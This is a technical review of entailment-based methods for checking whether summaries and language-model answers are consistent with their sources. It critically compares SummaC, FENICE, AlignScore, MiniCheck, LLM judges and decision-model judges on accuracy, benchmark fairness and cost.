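Scoring source sentences one at a time misses support that is spread over several of them, even adjacent ones. Suppose a source says, "The company closed its Leeds plant in March. It had employed 400 people." A summary says that the plant that closed in March employed 400 people. Neither source sentence mentions both the closure and the number of employees, so neither entails the claim, and the claim's maximum score is low. Laban and colleagues themselves noted this limit for summaries that fuse several source sentences into one.

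In the example, "it" also loses its referent once the program splits off the second sentence. Lost referents usually cause missed support, but they can also cause false support. For example, "He resigned in May" looks like good evidence that the chairman resigned in May, even if the preceding sentence was about the finance director.

Taking a maximum also gives the classifier many chances to be wrong. If a passage that doesn't support a claim has a probability q of seeming to, and the mistakes are independent, then the chance that at least one of M passages seems to support it is

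1 − (1 − q)^M

With q at 2%, the chance of at least one mistake is 6% for three passages and 64% for 50. To keep it at 5% over 50 passages, q would have to be about 0.1%. The true chance should be lower than these figures because mistakes are not independent: a classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar sentences. Even so, the same invented claim will tend to score higher against a longer source, which is a problem for anyone who tunes a threshold on news articles of 20 sentences and applies it to reports of 200.

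The last drawback is computing time. SummaC processed 435 articles a minute, compared with 6,200 for a single pass over each article, and the articles were only about 33 sentences long. Checking a ten-sentence summary against a 200-sentence report takes 2,000 runs of the classifier, although these can be done in parallel.

### Retrieving a few passages first

Selecting the relevant passages before scoring can reduce the running time and the number of chances for false support. *LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) does this for summaries of scientific papers. The method turns every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each summary sentence, it finds the three source sentences with the most similar embeddings and adds the sentences immediately before and after each one, which restores the referents of some pronouns. It scores the summary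 sentence against each of these snippets, keeps the best score, and averages the best scores across the summary.

The tests used BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary sentence given the snippet, so the results apply to an entailment classifier only by analogy. The table gives rank correlations (Kendall's tau) with human consistency ratings.

| Method | PubMed papers | ArXiv papers | PubMed papers, LongEval |
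|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, source cut to fit | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The first two columns make the method look better than it is. Bishop and colleagues collected those ratings themselves. To spare annotators from reading whole papers, they showed them only the two most similar snippets for each sentence, selected with sentence embeddings, as the method does. If the real evidence was elsewhere, the annotators and the method both missed it. The annotators for LongEval, an older dataset, considered the whole article. The method's correlation on LongEval is 0.29, barely above that of counting shared word pairs, and the dataset has only 40 summaries.

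The number of snippets had little effect on correlation, which was 0.605 with one, 0.610 with three and 0.575 with every sentence in the paper. The lower correlation with every sentence is consistent with false support, but the difference is too small to prove anything with 90 summaries. Using snippets more clearly saved time, taking 8 seconds for 15 summaries instead of 134.

Similarity is an unreliable way to find evidence, because a sentence can share a claim's topic without supporting or refuting it. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* therefore uses the entailment classifier itself for retrieval. Its model, SENTLI, is a T5-Large trained on SNLI, MNLI, ANLI, FEVER and VitaminC. One test used ContractNLI, where the premise is a contract of about 80 sentences. For the claim that confidential information includes only technical information, a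 similarity search returned a clause on using confidential information only for the project. SENTLI's contradiction score identified the clause that refutes the claim by defining confidential information as "any information of whatever form".

In 61% of cases across the dataset, the passage SENTLI ranked first was one that annotators had marked as evidence. When each method had to find 80% of the evidence, 41% of what SENTLI returned was relevant, compared with 31% for the best similarity method. But this kind of retrieval still has to score every sentence, so it saves no time. It can also still produce false support, because taking the maximum always selects a sentence, even when none supports the claim. For the claim about technical information, the sentence with the highest entailment score in the contract was the fragment "You the subject-matter expert".

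SENTLI addresses this by reranking. It joins the K sentences with the highest entailment scores and the K with the highest contradiction scores into one premise, then runs the classifier again. It does this with the two groups in both orders and averages the scores, to avoid favouring whichever group comes first. The classifier can then compare apparent support with apparent conflict and combine sentences that were far apart in the document. On ContractNLI, the average F1 score for entailment and contradiction rose from 0.415 to 0.511 with K = 1 and to 0.528 with K = 5. An earlier model trained on the dataset's contracts reached 0.595.

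The gain is doubtful for news summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy on the SummaC datasets. The last column leaves out Polytope, on which SENTLI does little better than chance. The paper attributes this to Polytope's labels, which it says treat omitted content as an inconsistency.

| Method | Six datasets | Without Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, zero-shot | 72.1% | 74.1% |
| SENTLI in place of SummaC's classifier, mean | 73.3% | 77.5% |
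| SENTLI with reranking, mean | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| SENTLI with reranking, minimum | 73.5% | 77.2% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the better classifier. Reranking doesn't improve results when the scores are averaged. Taking the minimum score, which was more than three points worse than taking the mean in Laban and colleagues' test, now works about as well. That makes sense if the classifier makes fewer mistakes on single sentences, because any one of those mistakes can change the minimum.

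### Smaller claims and larger passages

A summary sentence often states several facts, and a classifier has to give all of them one score. Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024), in *FENICE*, split summaries further, into claims that each state one fact. A language model (GPT-3.5, or a small T5 trained to imitate it) writes out the claims, and Laurer's larger DeBERTa classifier scores them without any further training. The score for a claim and a passage is p_E − p_C, and the procedure is as follows:

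1. Score the claim against every source sentence and keep the best match.
2. Find the names and descriptions in that sentence that refer to someone or something mentioned elsewhere, substitute the other wordings, and score again.
3. If the best score is still below 0.8, score the claim against every run of five consecutive sentences and against the whole document, and use the highest of those scores.
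4. Average over the claims.

Step 2 deals with sentences that don't make clear who or what they refer to. One article says that "the 24-years-old player" might miss matches, and the summary names the rugby player Billy Vunipola. The classifier gave the pair a score of only 0.6, because nothing in the article's sentence identifies the player as Vunipola. Replacing the description with his name makes this clear.

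Scirè and colleagues added the steps one at a time to measure what each contributes. They tested on news summaries from the newer systems in AggreFact, used one threshold for each group of articles, and reported balanced accuracy.

| Version | CNN/Daily Mail | BBC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentences against source sentences | 52.2% | 59.6% | 55.9% |
| Claims against source sentences | 54.3% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
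| With substituted names | 59.7% | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| With longer passages | 70.5% | 72.8% | 71.6% |

The method in the first row is close to SummaC's, and on these summaries it is barely better than guessing. Splitting the source into longer passages adds 10.1 points, almost twice as much as the other two steps together. This fits the result for the VitaminC classifier, which did no worse when given whole articles.

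When a language model splits a summary into claims, it may leave one out. The missing claim is never checked, and if it was false, the summary's score goes up. Scirè and colleagues used word overlap to measure how well extracted claims covered the claims people had written for the same summaries, and GPT-3.5 scored 70.9 out of 100. Different wording explains some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it. The quality of the claims also affects the final accuracy, which fell from 71.6% to 68.9% when the small T5 wrote them.

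They also tested FENICE on 338 summaries of 26 fiction stories, which averaged 664 sentences. An expert spent about two hours reading each story. FENICE scored 66.2%, against 61.7% for MENLI, Chen and Eger's method, and 61.3% for AlignScore. A fifth of the summaries were set aside for tuning, so FENICE's lead over MENLI rests on about 270 summaries of a few stories. That lead is less reliable than the finding that all the scores are low.

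### Giving some sentences more weight

A plain average weights every summary sentence equally, but errors are not spread evenly. In *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, Zhong and Litman (2025) looked for errors in 3,138 labelled sentences from summaries of scientific papers and government reports. They used a parser that divides a text into clause-like units and arranges them in a tree, with central statements near the root and supporting detail further out.

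Sentences with errors tended to be complex. Only 10% of the sentences with a wrong name or entity consisted of a single unit, compared with 23% of the sentences without errors. Ungrammatical sentences were an exception, since 28% of them had a single unit. Sentences with errors also tended to be further from the root, and this difference was far too large to be due to chance.

Zhong and Litman use both patterns to adjust each sentence's score before combining the scores. If sᵢ is the sentence's score, xᵢ its closeness to the root on a scale from 0 to 1, x̄ the average closeness in the summary and hᵢ the height of the sentence's own part of the tree, the adjusted score is

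sᵢ* = (sᵢ^(1 + x̄ − xᵢ))^(1 + α·hᵢ)

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller, so the adjustment lowers the scores of peripheral and complex sentences. For example, if a sentence has a score of 0.8 and its closeness is 0.2 below average, the inner power lowers the score to 0.77. With a height of 3 and an α of 0.1, the outer power then lowers it to 0.71. A score of exactly 1 would not change, so the adjustment mostly affects sentences to which the classifier had already given lower scores.

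They also split the source along the branches of its tree, so that a passage is less likely to start in the middle of an argument. They report gains for several existing checkers on long-document benchmarks. They chose α on part of DiverSumm, the dataset that also supplied the labelled errors, so the results on other datasets are a fairer test.

The adjustment relies on an assumption about where errors usually occur and does not test whether a particular sentence contains one. This is reasonable for finding summaries to review but riskier for comparing two summarisers, because a system that writes long, faithful sentences would lose points for its style.

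### Does more context help?

In a November 2025 study, Mujahid and colleagues tested six metrics with seven kinds of rewriting meant to preserve the meaning, and also varied how much context each metric received. They used three datasets: science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and answers that draw on several computer science papers. People wrote all the summaries and answers. The study retrieved source sentences with the method from LongDocFACTScore. The table shows average scores for the unedited texts when each retrieved sentence was given alone and with two neighbouring sentences on each side.

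| Metric | Computer science | Stories | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, zero-shot | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.33 → 0.34 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 → 0.27 | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.64 |
| MiniCheck | 0.17 → 0.15 | 0.11 → 0.19 | 0.47 → 0.60 |
| UniEval | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.81 → 0.84 |
| BARTScore | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.15 → 0.16 |

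SummaC's scores barely changed because it splits a five-sentence snippet back into single sentences. The extra context gives it more candidates for the maximum but no way to combine them. AlignScore reads the snippet as a whole, and its scores rose a great deal.

The higher scores don't show that context improves accuracy. People wrote these texts, so most of them are presumably faithful, but they had no human labels for consistency either. A metric that gave every text a high score would also do well in this table, and UniEval's numbers don't exclude that possibility. Showing an improvement in accuracy would require evidence that unfaithful summaries still score low.

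The study also compared broad claims with specific ones, counting a claim as broad if its embedding was similar, on average, to those of all the sentences in the source. For stories and judgments, most metrics scored broad claims lower. Pairwise scoring should fail on a sentence that sums up a whole plot, because the evidence for it is scattered across the story. For the computer science answers, many metrics scored broad claims higher, perhaps because several papers state the same point directly. There were no labels to check against, though, so the broad claims about stories and judgments may really have been less accurate.

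### When human labels reward the mean

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue in *Averaging Bias* that human labels often don't follow the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary inconsistent. Most benchmarks ask annotators for one verdict on the whole summary, and an annotator who finds nine good sentences may accept the summary even if the tenth is unsupported. If labels did follow the strict rule, it would be easy to choose between the mean and the minimum.

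To test this, they had five open-weight language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. The mean of the sentence judgements correlated better with the human verdicts than the minimum did for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

The mean could outperform the minimum simply because one misjudged sentence can make the minimum wrong but changes the mean only slightly. Zhang and colleagues calculated how high a model's error rate would have to be for this alone to put the mean ahead. They then labelled 492 sentences by hand and found that every model's error rate was below that threshold. The calculation assumes that a model's mistakes are independent of each other, which is probably not quite true. For one benchmark, AggreFact-Other, the comparison also relies on only 28 usable sentences, because more than half of those sampled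 were fragments or unclear.

The result also depends on the measure. The table shows the largest model, Qwen3-32B, first with yes-or-no sentence judgements and then with probabilities.

| Benchmark | Correlation, minimum | Correlation, mean | ROC AUC, minimum | ROC AUC, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 78.5 | 76.9 |
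| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 76.9 | 78.3 |

With yes-or-no judgements, the minimum can only be 0 or 1, so it loses a lot of information. With probabilities and ROC AUC, the usual way to score an entailment baseline, the minimum is level or ahead everywhere except on HaluEval. Over all five models, it is ahead in ten of the 20 comparisons, tied in two and behind in eight, five of them on HaluEval. HaluEval is also unusual because its 10,000 "faithful" summaries are the reference summaries that came with the articles. Their labels therefore reflect where a text came from, and may be poor evidence of how an annotator weighs a mixed summary.

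The manual review is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues took summaries that annotators had labeled faithful but in which each of the five models had rejected at least one sentence. They reread the 78 sentences that all five models had rejected and found that the source did not support 61 of them. The reviewers knew that every sentence was under suspicion, which may have made them stricter, but annotators clearly do miss errors of this kind.

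A checker that averages scores can therefore agree with such labels better than a stricter one that is right more often. Reporting baseline results for both the mean and the minimum can guard against this. Testing on data such as FRANK and QAGS, where annotators judged each sentence, also helps.

When Zhang and colleagues split human-labelled sentences into single facts, the mean score again correlated better than the minimum score in all ten comparisons. Even sentence-level labels can miss an error. For example, annotators accepted one sentence that refers to Resolution 20-0386, although the resolution in the source is 21-0386.

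## Comparing the baseline with trained checkers and language-model judges

Human labels that overlook single errors can also distort a comparison between checkers. If one checker averages its sentence scores and another takes the minimum, such labels favour the averaging one, even if the other has the better classifier. A fair comparison should hold everything constant except the checkers themselves:

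- All checkers get the same source passages and the same split of the checked text.
- Each checker has its own threshold, tuned on the same development texts, because 0.5 is stricter for some checkers than for others.
- No checker has learned from the test dataset, including its training portion.
- The results include the cost per text, since a two-point gain may not be worth a hundredfold price.

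Few published comparisons meet all four conditions, and the ones they miss can change the ranking.

### An early comparison with GPT-4

In 2024, Sanyal and colleagues compared an NLI classifier with GPT-4 on ten datasets. Three are NLI datasets. Five contain questions about a text or situation. A program combined each question with each of its answer options to form a statement, which counts as supported if the option is correct. The other two use a human-written explanation as the premise and the answer it explains as the hypothesis.

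Sanyal and colleagues drew 100 items from each dataset and gave them to Nie's RoBERTa checkpoint, GPT-4 and crowdworkers. The table shows macro-F1. The last column shows the score for always choosing the more common label, which they calculated on the full datasets.

| Dataset | Type | RoBERTa | GPT-4 | People | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | NLI | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
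| FEVER | NLI | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| ANLI | NLI | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| CosmosQA | Questions | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| SocialIQA | Questions | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| DREAM | Questions | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| BoolQ | Questions | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| RACE | Questions | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Entailer | Explanations | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| ECQA | Explanations | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
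| Average | | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.73 | – |

RoBERTa's win on FEVER may partly reflect the checkpoint's training data, which includes FEVER and ANLI. Its small lead on WANLI is more credible, though WANLI was built from examples in MNLI, which is also in the training data. RoBERTa beat GPT-4 without such overlap on Entailer, where most items need only one simple deduction.

Macro-F1 makes the checkers look worse on ECQA than they are. Every ECQA item is supported, so a checker that makes even one mistake gets an F1 of zero for the unsupported label, and its macro-F1 can't exceed 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.48, which means it accepted about 92% of the items, and RoBERTa scored 0.37, which means it accepted about 59%.

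Most of the gap between RoBERTa and GPT-4 came from the question datasets, where RoBERTa averaged 0.53 and GPT-4 averaged 0.76. Some of these items require combining several parts of a text, which GPT-4 did better than the crowdworkers. But others need knowledge that the premise doesn't contain. In one SocialIQA item, Austin has built Quinn's house, and the statement labeled as supported is that Quinn would feel grateful for the hard work. That is the best of the three options, but the premise doesn't mention Quinn's feelings. Under the strict definition of consistency, the right label is neutral, but a classifier that chooses it is marked wrong.

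Such items are common. Graduate students reviewed 400 items from ANLI, CosmosQA, SocialIQA and Entailer, and found that about 30% lacked a piece of general knowledge and about 25% lacked a fact specific to the situation. The overall gap of 0.12 therefore overstates GPT-4's advantage at checking a summary against its article.

### Training a verifier by ranking

Sanyal and colleagues also trained their own verifier from Flan-T5-xxl, which has 11 billion parameters. Ordinary training pushes the scores of supported statements towards one and those of unsupported statements towards zero. This fits the question datasets poorly, because a wrong option is often only less plausible than the right one. For example, one wrong option describes Quinn as "intrigued by the building of the house", which could well be true.

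Their alternative was to train on a premise p with two hypotheses, where p supports h more strongly than h′. If s is the verifier's score, the loss is

loss = max(0, s(p, h′) − s(p, h) + m)

The loss is zero once h scores higher than h′ by at least the margin m. With m = 0.3, scores of 0.8 for h and 0.6 for h′ give a loss of 0.1, while scores of 0.8 and 0.4 give none. The published formula swaps the two scores, which is presumably a misprint because it would train the model to prefer the weaker hypothesis. The weaker hypotheses came from wrong answer options and from GPT-3.5, which wrote statements that contradict the premise.

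On the full datasets, the ranking verifier averaged 0.78, compared with 0.77 for ordinary training, 0.71 for Flan-T5-xxl without further training and 0.79 for GPT-4. The training data included ANLI, RACE and ECQA; on the other seven datasets, the verifier and GPT-4 both averaged 0.82.

The evidence for ranking itself is weaker. Ranking raised the CosmosQA score from 0.66 to 0.83, but the two training methods performed equally well over the other nine datasets, and ranking did slightly worse on all three NLI datasets. A consistency checker judges a single text, so it probably gains little from a method designed to compare options.

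Sanyal and colleagues used the verifier to filter chains of reasoning. A common way to improve a model's answers is to sample many chains and take a majority vote over their answers. They added a check before the vote:

1. Sample 40 chains for a question.
2. Turn the question and each chain's answer into a statement.
3. Score each statement with its chain as the premise.
4. Keep the five chains with the highest scores and let only those vote.

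The table shows accuracy averaged over three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model that wrote the chains | Vote over all 40 | Filter with Flan-T5-xxl | Filter with the ranking verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 58.6% | 64.2% | 67.0% |
| Codex-001 | 59.6% | 64.4% | 68.7% |
| LaMDA-137B | 67.2% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| ChatGPT | 87.3% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

The filter removes chains that are incomplete, go off topic or support a different option. It can't catch a chain that supports its answer with false statements, because it checks the answer only against the chain. The gain was small for ChatGPT, the strongest of the four models, and nearly all of it came from the filter without special training.

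### How AlignScore and MiniCheck differ from plain NLI

Newer checkers keep the input and output of an entailment classifier but change the training data. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (2024) describes AlignScore, published by Zha, Yang and colleagues in 2023, as a RoBERTa model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks: NLI, question answering, paraphrasing, fact verification, semantic similarity, information retrieval and summarisation. It can return a yes-or-no verdict, one of the three NLI labels or a number. It splits long sources into chunks of 350 tokens, so neighbouring sentences usually stay together.

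For *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett instead had GPT-4 construct examples in which the evidence for a claim is spread over several sentences. For the claim "The plant that closed in March employed 400 people," GPT-4 would write one sentence about the closure and another about the number of employees, so that only the two together support the claim. A document containing both sentences becomes a supported example, and removing one of them produces an unsupported example. They made other examples by removing sentences from news articles.

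Pairwise methods such as SummaC are poorly suited to these examples. *MiniCheck* reports that the largest of its original models, with 770 million parameters, matches GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost.

*Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* calls AlignScore and MiniCheck "NLI-based", as do many other papers. But a good result for either checker doesn't show how well an off-the-shelf classifier would do, and neither does TrueTeacher's lead over its teacher.

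### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

Tang and colleagues also built a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, by combining datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. Unlike *TRUE*, it focuses on text from large language models. One of its datasets, ClaimVerify, contains statements from four AI search engines and the web pages they cited. Another, ExpertQA, contains language models' answers to questions written by specialists in 32 fields, who also judged the answers.

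MiniCheck beat all systems of comparable size on this benchmark. A later version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, was trained on data that Llama-3.1-405B generated. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reports that it outperformed much bigger models, which the leaderboard's maintainers attribute to careful data selection. That ranking dates from when Llama-3.1-405B was the strongest open model available for commercial use, so it doesn't show how the checker compares with language-model judges from late 2026.

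MiniCheck did best on the five datasets of cited claims that both benchmarks share, but its lead was small, with an average ROC AUC of 82.8 against 81.4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* suggests that MiniCheck likely did best because the team that designed it also chose the datasets, which may favour their model. On ExpertQA, no checker scored above 63.5.

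### Twenty-two datasets

For that comparison, three checkers were trained on 11 datasets with human labels and tested, along with other methods, on 22 datasets. Some of the 22 have several parts, so each method has 27 scores. The trained checkers accept 2,048 tokens and judge the whole source in one pass.

The researchers trained their own models on the training portions of seven of the test datasets, so the published averages favour those models. The table separates these seven datasets from the rest. All figures are ROC AUC.

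| Checker | Seven datasets used in training | Other 20 test sets | All 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large, fine-tuned | 87.1 | 75.7 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 84.1 | 75.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 78.4 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| MiniCheck | 79.7 | 75.6 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 74.5 | 75.3 | 75.1 |
| AlignScore-large | 78.5 | 71.2 | 73.1 |

The fine-tuned models lose their lead on the 20 test datasets they were not trained on, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scores slightly higher. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's score by 9.6 points on the seven datasets used in training and by 0.6 points on the others.

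One unusual test set, the CNN/Daily Mail part of FIB, affects these averages. Its inconsistent summaries almost always resemble the article more than its consistent ones do, so the overlap measure ROUGE-L has an AUC of 4.7. AlignScore-large scored 13.2 on this set and the prompted Llama model scored 89.9. Without it, the prompted Llama model and AlignScore-large average between 74 and 75. The fine-tuned Llama model, MiniCheck, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Flan-T5-Large average between 76.8 and 77.4, and the differences among these four are too small to justify preferring one of them.

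The results only weakly support the idea that prompted judges handle long sources better than trained checkers do. On WANLI, where premises average 17 words, AlignScore-large scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo (83.9 to 81.5). On ClaimVerify, where sources average 1,582 words, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than AlignScore-large (78.8 to 70.4), but MiniCheck scored higher than both (81.1). On the long articles of InstruSum, GPT-3.5 Turbo was at chance (50.5).

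The comparison does not include a plain three-label classifier, so it does not show how much AlignScore and MiniCheck gain from their additional training data.

### Plain NLI in 2026

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six methods for detecting wrong answers, including a plain classifier, a DeBERTa-v3-large model trained on MNLI. The methods were tested on 600 answers from four language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from TruthfulQA, 50 from Natural Questions and 50 from ARC-Challenge.

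| Method | ROC AUC | Language-model passes per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model rates its own answer | 68.8 | 5 |
| Agreement among five answers | 63.8 | 5 |
| NLI classifier | 58.4 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 52.7 | 5 |
| Language-model judge | 51.0 | – |
| Retrieval and NLI | 45.4 | 0 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies among several answers to the same question. Cherif found that the scores from semantic entropy, the judge and the retrieval method ran in the wrong direction, and reversed them.

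Cherif's experiment doesn't show how NLI compares with a judge or self-evaluation at checking factual consistency, even though NLI did better than the judge and worse than self-evaluation in the table. Cherif labelled the answers by comparing them with the datasets' correct answers, so the test measures truth rather than consistency with a source. TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge also don't come with source documents, so an entailment classifier has no proper premise.

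The NLI score in *HalluScan* is one minus the average p_E, and 74% of the scores were 0.9 or higher, so the average p_E was usually 0.1 or lower. This is evidence against Cherif's explanation that the classifier did poorly because it gave fluent text high entailment probabilities. Missing or irrelevant premises would likely produce such low probabilities, but they don't explain everything, because the classifier did worst (41) on Natural Questions, whose questions come with a passage.

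Pooling the three datasets also distorts the AUC. The models were wrong on 93% of the TruthfulQA items, 74% of the Natural Questions items and 2.5% of the ARC-Challenge items. A detector that ignored the answers and ranked the items only by dataset would have a pooled AUC of about 91, far above all six methods. A method can therefore do well by scoring the datasets differently, even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within any of them.

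*OpenHalDet* covers 17 datasets and 16 detectors, but none of the detectors uses entailment to check an answer against its source. SelfCheck-NLI, which it does include, is Manakul and colleagues' method and uses no source document. On RAGTruth, where source passages are available, the method's AUC ranges from 60.6 to 71.3 depending on which model wrote the answers. It also needs five additional answers for every text it checks, so readers who mistake it for an NLI baseline would underestimate the compute such a baseline requires. *OpenHalDet* recommends reporting compute together with accuracy, since it found that detectors with similar AUCs often differ greatly in running time.

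### A classifier that misses the main error

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) used an entailment classifier on a more suitable task. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 clinical trial records for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries in total. A small DeBERTa classifier scored each summary sentence with the trial record as premise, and Williams averaged p_E over the sentences.

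One annotator rated 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. The rank correlation between the average p_E and the overall rating was 0.304, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.53. Unsupported claims were the most common problem, with an average rating of 1.55, but the correlation between the average p_E and the ratings for this problem was effectively zero (−0.058).

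Williams's explanation is that entailment measures only whether a claim is compatible with the source, so a plausible invention can get a normal score. But a claim that is merely compatible is neutral, and a good classifier should give it a low p_E. A more likely explanation is that this classifier gave a low p_E to nearly everything. The three models' average p_E scores were between 0.16 and 0.25, which leaves little room for unsupported sentences to score lower than supported ones.

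The input may explain the poor result. Trial records are long and structured, unlike the premises in NLI datasets. Williams also puts the outcome results in the record's last field, so if a record exceeded the classifier's input limit, truncation would have removed the evidence for the summary's most important claims. With 51 summaries and one annotator, the study can't separate these causes.

Williams then used the same score to test whether adding research abstracts to the prompt makes summaries more faithful. The average p_E over 1,800 pairs rose by 0.0125, a statistically significant difference. But the score doesn't track the most common error, so the increase is poor evidence that the summaries contained fewer unsupported claims.

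### What a check costs

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* weakens what used to be the strongest argument for an entailment classifier, its low price. Decision models choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each, much like an entailment classifier, but they follow a written instruction. The study compared five of them with gpt-6-sol, a general language model, on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth. The costs below are per 1,000 texts, converted from the published totals.

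| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Errors missed | False alarms | Cost per 1,000 texts | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.03 | 0.34 |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $4.10 | 2.00 |
| jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.08 | 0.28 |
| d1 | 75.8% | – | – | $0.07 | 0.32 |
| clef | 68.2% | – | – | $0.41 | 0.62 |
| gpt-6-luna | 64.0% | – | – | $0.16 | 0.26 |

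The study has no NLI row, but figures from Laban and colleagues allow a rough comparison. At the speeds they measured and a graphics card rental price of $2 an hour, checking 1,000 whole articles would cost about half a cent with their MNLI classifier and about 8 cents with SummaC, which is more than with pplx. The texts and hardware differ, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Still, a plain classifier is now hundreds of times cheaper than a large judge but only a few times cheaper than the cheapest decision model, and splitting the source can eliminate the smaller advantage.

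The top three judges have nearly the same balanced accuracy but make very different mistakes. In the earlier example of 2,000 texts with 100 inconsistent ones, pplx would catch 69 of the inconsistent texts and flag about 129 texts in total, so 53% of its flags would be correct. Gpt-6-sol would catch 94 but flag about 641 texts, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. Every judge used a threshold of 0.5, and tuning the threshold for each judge would shrink some of these differences.

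Combining cheap judges worked better than using an expensive one. When pplx passed its least confident cases to jev, balanced accuracy rose to 84.6%, at a few per cent of gpt-6-sol's cost. An entailment classifier could also serve as the first stage, but there is little evidence that this works. Cherif estimated an AUC of 63.4 for a system that sends 40% of answers to NLI and the rest to costlier methods. That figure is the weighted average of the separate methods' AUCs, which is not a valid way to calculate the AUC of a combined system.

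Compute figures can also leave out steps. *HalluScan* lists NLI as needing no language-model passes, although a prompted language model first splits each answer into claims.

### Reproducibility

A company may shut down a language-model judge that it hosts. Sanyal and colleagues' GPT-3.5 results come from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI shut down in January 2024, so nobody can rerun them. Nie's RoBERTa checkpoint, a downloadable entailment classifier from the same table, is still available. Judges with downloadable weights, such as Flan-T5 and Llama, also avoid this problem.

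Changing the prompt affects scores less than one might expect, at least in the one careful test here. Sanyal and colleagues tried six wordings with Flan-T5-xxl, and average macro-F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.72. Adding two solved examples raised that model's score from 0.71 to 0.74 but lowered GPT-4's from 0.79 to 0.77. Changes of two or three points are still larger than many published differences between methods, so papers should report the exact prompt.

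A language-model judge's stated confidence can be a poor basis for a threshold. Across the five types of error in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, gpt-6-sol reported confidence of 0.9 or higher in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its mistakes. Raising the threshold would remove few of those mistakes. Entailment classifiers can also be badly calibrated, but users can read their probabilities directly and rescale them.

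Researchers can also check the training data of most entailment classifiers for overlap with the test data, but the training data of a commercial judge is usually secret. A checkpoint released in 2021 can't have been trained on a benchmark from 2026, but a new judge may have been.

### When beating the baseline means something

A win over an entailment classifier is informative when the test is fair. The labels should show whether the source supports the text being checked, the source should fit within the classifier's input limit, and the classifier should do clearly better than both chance and word overlap. If a new checker then wins on data that neither was trained on, it has probably learned something that models don't learn from NLI data.

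Beating the classifiers in *HalluScan* or *Faithful by Design* would prove much less, because a method could win by using general knowledge or by receiving the part of the record that contains the results. Beating a small MNLI model that has to judge whole articles without splitting them would also prove much less.

When RoBERTa beats GPT-4 on Entailer, Entailer is a poor dataset for demonstrating the value of a larger judge. The developer of a checker that is expensive to run should look for texts on which a well-configured classifier fails and check by hand that the labels are right. Adding MiniCheck or a cheap decision model to the comparison then shows whether the task needs the expensive checker or whether a better inexpensive one is enough.
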